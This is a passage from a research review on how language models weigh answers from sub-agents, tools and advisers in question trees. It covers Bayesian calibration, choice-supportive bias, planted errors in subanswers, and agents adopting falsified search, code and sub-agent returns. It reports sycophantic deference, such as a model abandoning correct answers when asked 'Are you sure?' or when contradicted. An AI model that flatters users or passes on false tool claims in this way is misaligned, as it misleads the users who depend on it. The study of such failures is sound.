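Contradictions had little effect on copying but did much more harm when GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and choose its own answer from four options. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible. So telling the model to trust its own knowledge protected it least against plausible contradictions, which are also the hardest for a node worker to spot.

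GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer in about 6% of cases under a similar instruction. The models and the wording differed, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors. The difference in the false text probably explains more of the gap between the two results. His sentences named a person picked at random, whereas the plausible passages in *Task Matters* were real texts supporting an answer that the original question sets treat as acceptable. The 33.7% therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 followed the instruction, not how often it was right, since changing its answer on a disputed question after reading a good passage may have been reasonable.

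More forceful instructions helped little. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, accuracy at ignoring a plausible contradiction was 18.5% with "try to" in the prompt and 23.1% with "MUST strictly and exclusively". The same forceful wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks from 44.5% to 30.8%.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model family. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to use only the retrieved text, to prefer it, or to prefer their own memory, and scored each answer against what the instruction required. When the text contradicted the models' knowledge, Llama 3.1 models did up to 10 points worse under the instruction to use only the text than under the other two, while Qwen2.5 models did nearly 20 points better. A node worker's prompt therefore needs retesting when its model changes.

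Instructions don't fully control a worker that is checking answers, either. *Task Matters* had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference answer without using its own knowledge. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful. Over 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A node worker asked only whether a child reported its source faithfully may likewise mark the reply down for a claim it believes is false.

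An instruction to rely on one source moves a worker towards always accepting or always overriding the child's answer. Which is better depends on the child's accuracy, as in the earlier example of 400 questions. None of the prompts in these experiments included this accuracy.

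## Advice from another model whose accuracy is stated

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, Google DeepMind and University College London, 2025) compares how a model responds to another model's advice with what the Bayesian rule requires. The researchers told the model how accurate its adviser was (r) and measured its confidence in its own answer (c). Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

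Each question asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, the right one and another about 50% higher or lower. For Ban Pa Sak, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. After the model had chosen, a second prompt described another language model, trained on the same data, and stated its accuracy on these questions, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The prompt also included that model's answer, which either agreed with the first model's or opposed it. In a third version, "xx" replaced the answer, so the prompt contained no new information. The researchers invented the other model, including its answers and accuracy, so that they could try every combination on each of 2,000 questions.

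### Hiding the first answer

In half of the trials, the second prompt had "xx" in place of the model's first answer. This wouldn't work with people, who would remember an answer they had just given. A language model's only record of the conversation is the text in its prompt, so editing that text removes the answer completely. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b" instead of asking how sure it was, because they would have had to hide that reply too.

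Those probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them using 40,000 other questions, of which Gemma got 75.6% right. Rescaling turns a raw probability of 98% into a confidence of about 76%.

Across all three kinds of advice (opposing, agreeing and blank), Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, it switched 85.0% of the time with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or was blank.

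Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to become surer of a choice because you have made it. It was clearest when the advice was blank. Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly what the rule required when its earlier answer was hidden, but 21 points too high when that answer was visible, even though the answer was not new evidence.

Two further experiments ruled out simple explanations. The first tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. The researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. The second tested whether text in the prompt outweighs what a model learnt in training. The researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first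 answer were both in the text. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when it could see its first answer (17.2% against 33.2%). A node worker can therefore still favour its own earlier answer even with its source document in the prompt.

### One trial worked through

Suppose the model is 80% sure that Ban Pa Sak is at 25.3, and another model that is right 70% of the time answers 16.8. Under the rule, 25.3 gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 16.8 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model's confidence in 25.3 should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, which is still high enough for it to keep its answer.

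Kumaran and colleagues plotted how often Gemma changed its mind at each level of confidence. It nearly always switched until its confidence reached a certain point, where the rate dropped steeply and it mostly kept its answer. Judging by the steepness of the curve, if Gemma was 80% sure and its first answer was hidden, it would have switched to the answer of an adviser whose stated accuracy was 70% about nine times in ten.

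The rule also calls for an abrupt switch, at c = r, but Gemma's came at much too high a confidence:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which the rule keeps the first answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In effect, Gemma treated a 60% adviser as if it were right 92% of the time. (In the researchers' own example, the model's first answer was 25.3, which must be wrong because 25.3 is about 50% more than 16.8. Switching would have been lucky there, but the rule can only go by what the model had reason to believe.)

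Gemma's deference may be less unreasonable than the rule implies. The researchers applied the rule as if a 70% adviser were right 70% of the time on every question. But a model trained on the same data would probably find the same questions easy, so it might be right 90% of the time on the ones where Gemma is 90% sure. This can't explain the first row, where the adviser is right half the time on two-option questions. Its advice is no better than a coin toss on any question, unless it does worse than chance on some of them, yet Gemma still usually gave up answers that it was 70% sure of.

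Averaged over all the stated accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as the rule required, while agreeing advice raised it 1.10 times as much. The first figure probably understates the overreaction to weak advisers, because the average includes advisers who are 100% accurate. When one of them disagrees, the correct response is to drop to zero confidence, and a model can't drop further than that.

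The second figure looks almost ideal only if the two models make independent mistakes. A node worker whose children are copies of itself should give their agreement less weight.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the excessive response to contradiction may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people like and can teach a model to defer to people. They don't think this is the full explanation, because a tendency to please would also make a model overrate agreement, and Gemma hardly did.

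### Which results held for other models

The table shows what four models did when the advice opposed their answers. The last two columns give the average gap between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence the rule required.

| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Gap from the rule, hidden | Gap from the rule, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
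| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 34 points too low | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 31 points too low | 25 points too low |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

All four models showed choice-supportive bias. Across all three kinds of advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 15 percentage points less often when it could see its first answer. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 42.6% when it couldn't. GPT-4o also overreacted to contradiction, by a factor of 2.44. The researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this overreaction because OpenAI doesn't give access to its token probabilities, and they ran the model on only 150 questions per condition. They didn't analyse a fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, any further because it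 changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it than when it didn't.

For the Gemma models, the two biases roughly cancelled out, leaving the result close to the rule. Seeing its own answer made the model too sure, and being contradicted made it too unsure. The gaps are averages in which these opposite errors offset each other, so a small gap doesn't mean that the model was right to keep or switch its answer on any given question. In GPT-4o, a visible answer did little to counter the opposing advice. Showing node workers their own first answers would have made Gemma more resistant to its children's mistakes, but would have done much less for GPT-4o.

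### Who the answer comes from

The researchers also showed Gemma its first answer but said it came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the first answer was hidden.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six recent open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model was reduced this overconfidence. Software that runs a tree could do the same with a node worker's first answer, although Gemma's results suggest that the worker would then abandon that answer more easily when its children disagree.

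The software may also paste in a child's answer under a particular label, such as a user's message, a document or the output of a tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested the user and document labels on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics, each with a right or wrong claim from the user, one from a document, or both.

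In 39 of 54 pairings of a model with a question set, the document's claim influenced the answer more than the user's. Post-training seems to be partly responsible. On average, the base Llama models gave the user's claims 1.19 times as much influence as the document's, but the versions trained as assistants gave them only 0.85 times as much. The preference nearly disappeared when GPT-4o rewrote the claims to fit the context of the question instead of just stating an answer. The influence of a child's answer may therefore depend more on its label when the child returns a bare "1996" than when it returns a sentence or two of explanation.

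Labelling a source as human or machine also matters, though perhaps less than the literature suggests. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) ran many rounds in which they showed ChatGPT-4 how two predictors had done in the previous round, then had it combine their numerical predictions. They measured each prediction's weight by how close the model's final figure came to it. A prediction labelled as human got about 1.5 points less weight out of 100 than an unlabelled one when both predictors made large errors, and 1.2 points less when both made small ones. An algorithm label made no significant difference.

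These effects are small. The abstract's claim that the model penalizes human errors more than an algorithm's is also doubtful, because in the researchers' regression each extra unit of error reduced an algorithm's weight slightly more than a human's. Their more useful finding is that the model's stated trust was a poor guide to its behaviour. When errors were large, it gave human predictions less weight but didn't rate them as significantly less trustworthy.

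In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw how an expert and an algorithm had performed and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had clearly done worse. A node worker's stated trust in a child is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will use the child's answers.

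### Newer models

The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment are now old, and the 2026 studies repeat only parts of it. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected 350,000 price recommendations from two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Some prompts included a suggested price. The largest effect came from asking "Are you sure?", after which Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even an implausible one. GPT-5.4 Mini revised its price more cautiously.

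"Are you sure?" contains no evidence about the price, so under the rule it should change nothing. Claude's reaction resembles GPT-4o's, which also gave up answers it could see. This matters for trees because asking a node worker "Are you sure?" as a seemingly harmless self-check may push it towards a child's answer that is already in the prompt.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found some contrary evidence when they ran experiments originally designed to reveal human biases on several families of models. On tasks about beliefs, the large advanced models often gave rational answers, and prompting models to decide rationally reduced their biases. The models may have done well partly because textbooks often include classic problems of this kind with their solutions. A node worker doesn't see contradictions in that form, so a model that solves the textbook problem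 could still overreact to a child's answer.

### When the prompt gives no accuracy

In most trees, nobody tells the node worker how accurate its child is, so it has to supply r itself. Li and colleagues tested models in a similar situation. They gave no accuracy for the user or the document, and they recorded each model's own answer in a separate prompt, so the model couldn't see it. On average, models kept a right answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source and the question set, and accepted a right correction 78% to 90% of the time. The models behaved as if a source of unknown accuracy was usually better informed than they were.

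Training can change this default. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of right and wrong claims, after which it kept its right answers against wrong claims 67% of the time, up from 18%. But it accepted right corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. By the same calculation as for ClashEval's correction, this training helps the earlier node worker, which is right 75% of the time, only if its child is less than about 84% accurate. (The training also raised the model's unaided accuracy from 66% to 75%, which this comparison leaves out.)

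A child's reported confidence is a weak substitute for its accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. For four models without reasoning, the ratings scored between 51% and 68%, and rescaled token probabilities scored between 62% and 80%. In these models and in four reasoning models, the ratings were better at predicting whether the model would give its answer to the user than whether the answer was right.

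Some of the ratings carried almost no information. On one question set, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time. A parent that takes such a number as r would always accept the child's answer. Human participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also relied too much on overconfident advisers.

Putting the child's verified accuracy in the node worker's prompt should help a little, because Gemma switched more often for more accurate advisers. But it switched far too readily at every stated accuracy. Even when the prompt gave an accuracy of 50%, Gemma usually kept its own answer only when it was at least 77% sure. That is a higher threshold than the rule sets for a child that is right 70% of the time, so no stated accuracy in the tested range would have made Gemma treat such a child correctly.

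The tree's software could make the comparison instead. As in ClashEval's correction, the worker would answer before seeing the child's reply, but the software would rescale the worker's token probabilities into a usable c and keep whichever answer has the higher of c and r. Unlike the percentile method, this takes the child's accuracy into account. The software needs enough verified questions of the right kind, because a child that is 70% accurate overall may be much better at dates than at the names of film directors.

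## Mistakes planted in the subanswers of a decomposed question

In the experiments so far, the planted answer and the model's own answer were to the same question, but in a question tree the planted answer would be to a smaller question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2023, in the study behind the example of The Shins and Paramore. They planted a mistake among the subanswers that a model had produced in separate contexts and checked whether its final answer changed.

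### How the model combined its subanswers

The model was an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, which tested combining facts, inferring an unstated reasoning strategy, knowledge of elementary science, and popular misconceptions.

In the decomposition stage, the model writes a list of subquestions, some of which refer to answers it doesn't have yet. It then answers the subquestions that don't depend on others, each in a fresh prompt that contains nothing else about the task. It uses these subanswers to revise the list, filling them in where later subquestions need them and dropping or rewriting the other subquestions. The model alternates between decomposing and answering until it signals that it has enough information. In the recomposition stage, it gets a new prompt with the original question and all the subquestions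 and subanswers, and picks an answer option.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with two methods that use a single context. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in prose before answering. In the other method, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another.

To plant a mistake, the researchers picked a step at random and had the same model replace it with a wrong one in a different context. For the version with separate contexts, they told the model to answer the subquestion incorrectly even if it could give the right answer, and gave examples of wrong answers, such as blue bananas and King Kong climbing the Eiffel Tower. The model then regenerated everything after the altered step and answered the original question again. They did this at three different steps in each sample of reasoning.

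One question was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. The planted subanswer was that spiders don't eat pests or parasites. The model asked no further subquestions and changed its answer from yes to no.

| Method | Accuracy | Final answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly, after 14 worked examples | 79.7% | not applicable | 16.6 points |
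| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the question-and-answer format. Moving from prose to subquestions in one context raised sensitivity by 19 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Separating the contexts added another 5 points but lowered accuracy by nearly 4. The researchers don't isolate the cause of that loss, but a child that can't see the original question has less information.

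### Faithfulness and exposure

Radhakrishnan and colleagues count a high rate of changed answers as a good result. They want people to be able to audit a model's reasoning, and they call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model keeps its answer after someone alters a step, the step may have had no effect on the answer, and an overseer learns little from reading it.

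The rate at which a worker changes its answer after a mistake is planted in a subanswer also measures how exposed it is to its children's mistakes. A perfectly faithful worker, by this measure, would change its answer whenever the planted mistake implied a different one, while a worker that caught every error would never change its answer. A rate of 33.6% meets neither standard.

The last column of the table shows the benefit of relying on subanswers. When the user's question included a wrong suggestion, the method with separate contexts lost the least accuracy, probably because the children never saw the suggestion and the model gave their answers a lot of weight. Giving their answers that much weight also makes the method vulnerable when a child is wrong.

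A worker can be faithful and still correct errors if it writes down its reason for an override, for example that it used 1996 instead of the child's 2006 because it remembers an album from 2001. Similarly, when subanswers support several options, Radhakrishnan and colleagues would like the model to discuss which one is right. Their recomposition prompt prevented such explanations because it ended partway through a sentence that the model could complete only with the letter of an option. Their measure would also have counted a justified override as ignored reasoning, because the override leaves the final answer unchanged.

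### What a changed answer leaves open

When the final answer stayed the same, the model may have detected the planted mistake, or the mistake may not have mattered. In one published sample, the question was what to call it when a shoe changes form at a certain temperature, and the planted subanswer ruled out the correct option, its melting range. The model then generated an extra subquestion pointing out that no option was left, and the child's reply restored the melting range. In a published chain-of-thought sample, the planted step stated that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves. Two steps later, the model concluded that nothing special happens, without mentioning the contradiction. Both samples count as unchanged, although only the first contains anything like a check.

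Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate, from reading samples, that over two-thirds of the altered reasoning contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share also holds for the method with separate contexts, the model followed at most about half of these mistakes. For chain of thought, it followed at most about 14%. The true figures may be lower because some answers may have changed for other reasons. The model regenerated the later steps with some randomness, and the researchers report no comparison in which it did so without a planted mistake.

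A changed answer can also be a better one. On the two sets with only yes/no questions, the method with separate contexts originally got 83% right, and any change to one of the 17% it got wrong made that answer right. If planted mistakes flipped right and wrong answers at the same rate, about one change in six would have been an improvement.

The test probably understates how vulnerable a worker is to its children's real mistakes. The model wrote the planted mistakes on request, often when it could have answered correctly, and the copy that combined the subanswers could often have answered correctly too. A child's real mistakes may be ones its parent would also make. Some of the planted mistakes were absurd, which also made them easier to reject.

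### Ignored, corrected or followed

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates outcomes that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to count together. Jia and Mu altered one step in a model's reasoning, removed the steps after it, and made the model continue from there. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so a wrong final answer was always a change from a right one. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

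| Question set | Accuracy on all questions | Ignored the mistake silently | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed planted mistakes more often on the kinds of question it found harder. Within the general-knowledge set, where the format and the types of mistake were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. This roughly fits the Bayesian rule, under which a worker should defer more when it knows less. But people decompose questions because they are hard, so a tree tends to need its workers' judgement where that judgement is weakest. Good decomposition helps because a worker can doubt a short answer such as "2006" more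 easily than a whole argument.

The columns for silent and open resistance are much less reliable than the last one. A language model did the sorting, and when Jia and Mu varied its instructions, the share of resisted mistakes that it labelled as silently ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people who read 500 cases agreed with each other almost perfectly, and mostly reclassified cases from "corrected" to "ignored". So the model often reached the right answer without any sign of having noticed the mistake, even when readers had its full text. (They also judged that Gemma had ignored the planted step in 40% of one sample of puzzle cases first labelled as followed, so the 40.9% may be too high.)

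Jia and Mu intend their test to represent, among other situations, a parent agent reading a sub-agent's output. It matches that situation only loosely, because the planted step was in the model's own reasoning, whereas a subanswer comes from elsewhere. A node worker also answers in a new prompt, where it can work out the question again from the start. Jia and Mu deliberately prevented their model from doing this.

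*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the effect of a planted error depended largely on where the text stated an answer. When correct working ended with a wrong answer, 7-billion-parameter models got almost nothing right, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' samples, chain-of-thought reasoning usually ended by stating an answer, but lists of subanswers did not. Part of the gap between 9.6% and 33.6% may therefore come from that final statement, which gave the model a chance to repair its reasoning before answering.

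### Planted errors in newer models

Most of the later tests plant errors in a model's own chain of thought. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) uses five kinds, including arithmetic slips, wrong unit conversions and skipped steps, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interrupts reasoning models partway through their reasoning. Jia and Mu tested one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and it followed planted mistakes less often than their two ordinary models. Training for reasoning may therefore make node workers less likely to follow such mistakes, though one small model is weak evidence.

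Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to repeating the 2023 test with newer models. They built six kinds of workflow, including a hierarchy, a debate and a vote, from three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. They then inserted errors into either a single agent's input or an input that several agents shared, which directly creates shared errors. Another model compared each agent's messages with its messages in an otherwise identical run without the inserted error.

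From these comparisons, they estimated how strongly each agent passes an error on. In simplified form, with one kind of error:

change in an agent's output = m × change in its input

An agent with m = 0.5 halves the error, and two such agents in a row leave a quarter of it. The full version replaces m with a matrix, because one kind of error can turn into another (a factual mistake can lead to an irrelevant answer), and it separately models how messages combine to form an agent's input. Multiplying these estimates along the workflow gave a predicted ranking of the conditions by how much an error changed the final output, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. Predicting the result directly, without modelling the individual agents, gave a correlation of 0.47. Giving extra retrieved evidence to one agent, chosen using the comparisons, raised accuracy by 19 points on average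 and used 16% more text.

If this holds for question trees, a designer could test each type of node worker separately and predict which one needs a check. But the scores measure how much the text changed, not how often the answer became wrong. A low m, like a low adoption rate, may also come from a worker that hardly uses its children's answers. Finding out would require a test that plants corrections as well as mistakes.

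### Root models that call copies of themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the model writes its own question tree as a computer program. The software stores a long text as a variable in a Python session and gives the root model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The root then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece with a question to another model call, and stores the replies in more variables. The root receives only a shortened version of anything the code prints.

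In one task, the system has to assign a category to almost every line of a long list and then compare the totals. The root's code can add up thousands of replies without the root reading any of them, so the program accepts every subanswer by default. The root can compare a reply with its own knowledge only if it chooses to read it. Code can still catch some errors, such as a reply that isn't one of the allowed categories, but it won't catch an allowed category assigned to the wrong line.

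Allowing more levels helped one model and often hurt another. With GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5 mini answering its calls, the score on a task about pairs of entries rose from 43.9 without calls to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels. The score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two on the category task, although it improved on a research task. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's losses to faulty code, which becomes more common when the sub-calls write code too. These results show how well each model can run a tree, but give little evidence of how it weighs a doubtful subanswer.

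Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found failures closer to a node worker's. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text. DeepSeek answered all 20 questions correctly without recursion, 17 with one level of recursion and 14 with two. In one of the two-level failures, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. The system returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. Wang attributes the error to the recursive calls answering from memory instead of the text.

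That answer is correct outside the task, but it answers a different question. A parent that compared it with its own knowledge would have found it convincing. The root could have checked it without relying on knowledge, by using a line of code to search the text for the returned numbers.

DeepSeek also checked too much. When asked whether one category was more common than another, it counted the categories but kept making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted. This took more than 12 minutes and produced a long explanation in the wrong format. Wang notes that the system has no mechanism for stopping such loops. A worker needs a limit on checks, or at least a rule to stop when another check couldn't change its answer.

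Wang's figures are weak evidence for a general trend. Each condition had 20 questions and a single run, so the drop from 17 to 14 could be chance. The most striking improvement, from 0% to 42.1% on the category task, is also misleading. Without recursion, DeepSeek found the answers but gave them in long explanations, which the scoring program rejected.

Regardless of these results, returning only the answer prevents errors in the child's discarded reasoning from misleading its parent or siblings, as *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out. This matters because Kortukov and colleagues found that merely mentioning a wrong answer can pull a model towards it.

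### Reading several versions of the subanswers

A worker can limit its checking by collecting a fixed number of answers and looking for contradictions among them. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) had a model decompose each question five times, using web search to answer the subquestions. They then gave all the subquestions and subanswers to a second prompted model, which wrote an explanation and a final answer. The second model's answers beat a majority vote over the five final answers on all seven question sets, by 0.6 to 5.7 points.

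The second model's largest gain over voting was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, where it scored 57.0 and voting scored 51.3. It scored 56.4 when it saw only one version, so nearly all of the gain came from having a separate step to read the subanswers and answer. The extra versions mattered more on StrategyQA, whose questions need an unstated strategy. There, the second model scored 70.0 with one version and 73.6 with five, while voting scored 72.2.

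A worked example in the prompt shows how to handle contradictory subanswers. The question is whether the English composer Robert Broderip lived in London all his life and wrote much of his music in the early nineteenth century. One subanswer places his life in the nineteenth century and another dates his composing to the late eighteenth, but both give Bristol as his home. The example's answer is no because he lived in Bristol, and it leaves the conflict over dates unresolved. A node worker can likewise use its budget to resolve a contradiction only when the answer to the parent question depends on it.

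When the answer did depend on a contradiction, the second model sometimes chose wrongly. Yoran and colleagues read 100 of its errors from each set and attributed 4% to 24% of them to contradictory statements among the subanswers. They don't report how many questions contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model accepted a false statement. On HotpotQA, a further 24% of the errors came from irrelevant search results, which led the model to make up an answer. All five versions came from the same model and search engine, so they could contain the same made-up answer.

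## Sub-agents and tools that return false results

A node worker built on current software often fetches its own evidence while answering a question. It searches the web, runs code or hands a document to another model, and the result enters its context. Developers use the word "agent" for a language model that works this way and "tools" for the things it calls on. If a tool returns something that contradicts what the model learnt in training, the agent faces a tool-memory conflict. Unlike a model that reads a planted passage, an agent can repeat the request or try another source.

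An early test of this conflict, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024), gave five models 300 small arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. Where the right answer was 25, the calculator might return 21, 205 or -25. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the same model's best without a calculator, because the models tended to copy the wrong number and invent working to justify it. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models a lot. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Adding a confidence score for each output did no better than the warning alone in most cases, even though the researchers calculated the score from how far the output was from the right answer, which a real calculator could not do.

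### Three tools with altered returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models on harder tasks with three tools. They took a correct return from each tool and changed only the part that contained the answer.

The web search task had 418 factual questions, and the agents wrote their own queries. Another model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. In other runs, the results gave the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name (Teslan Fengrave). The code task had 300 single-step calculations. The software multiplied or divided every number in the output by the same factor, which was between 1.01 and 2 in the milder version, and reversed the sign in half of the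 problems. In the sub-agent task, the closest to a question tree, the agents summarised documents from another model's reports.

The adoption rate covers every case in which the false content reached the agent, including questions that the model couldn't answer alone, where relying on a tool is hardly a fault. So the researchers also measured the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that each model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. In a question tree, adopting a false result on such a question would be a false acceptance. The table gives averages for the plausible errors.

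| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false return | Adopted it where the model was right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents were better at rejecting answers unrelated to the question than made-up ones. In the search task, they adopted 12.6% of the unrelated answers but 36.9% of the invented names and implausible figures. An invented name is the right kind of answer, and a model can't rule it out just because it doesn't recognize it.

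Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, took a 90-question version of the search test. They adopted the plausible false answer in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. The second range is rough because each model had few such questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the margin of error on this rate runs from 14% to 55%.

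### What agents did with a sub-agent's false report

In the sub-agent task, a user asks for summaries of three documents by title. The agent can pass each title to a tool described as a sub-agent that reads the document and returns one report. The tool actually returned a five-sentence summary that the researchers had prepared in advance. Some summaries were accurate, some replaced the true headline claim with a false one, and some added a false claim to an otherwise accurate summary. One summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, describes the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

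The 45 documents were 15 well-known papers from before the models' training data ended, 15 papers from after it ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. The table shows how often each model passed the false claim on to the user. All columns except the last are for a replaced headline claim.

| Model | Older papers | Novels | New papers | All documents | Documents the model got right alone | Added false claim |
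|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 38.6% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 15.9% | 44.6% | 45.9% | 35.5% | 22.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.0% | 42.0% | 59.7% | 42.2% | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 16.1% | 43.0% | 38.5% | 32.5% | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15.2% | 43.5% | 50.4% | 36.4% | 23.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.7% | 73.7% | 48.7% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 37.2% |
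| Gemma 4 31B | 15.6% | 0.7% | 51.3% | 22.5% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.6% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 61.4% | 49.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 3.3% | 54.1% | 23.9% | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 34.1% | 26.5% | 60.9% | 40.5% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.0% | 12.0% | 50.1% | 28.6% | 14.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.8% | 71.7% | 59.3% | 54.9% | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1% | 47.0% | 68.7% | 49.0% | 33.8% | 25.7% |
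| Muse Glimmer 30B | 31.9% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 49.9% | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Average | 24.0% | 40.8% | 55.4% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% |

The agents passed on false claims about new papers more than twice as often as false claims about famous older ones, which is the direction the Bayesian rule requires. The results for novels are harder to explain. The novels include *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, which almost certainly appeared many times in every model's training data. Yet Gemma 4 31B passed on 0.7% of the false claims about the novels, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed on 73.7%. The Gemini model had resisted false claims about the older papers better than any other model. A single adoption rate would therefore be a poor guide to how either model would treat a child's answer on a new subject.

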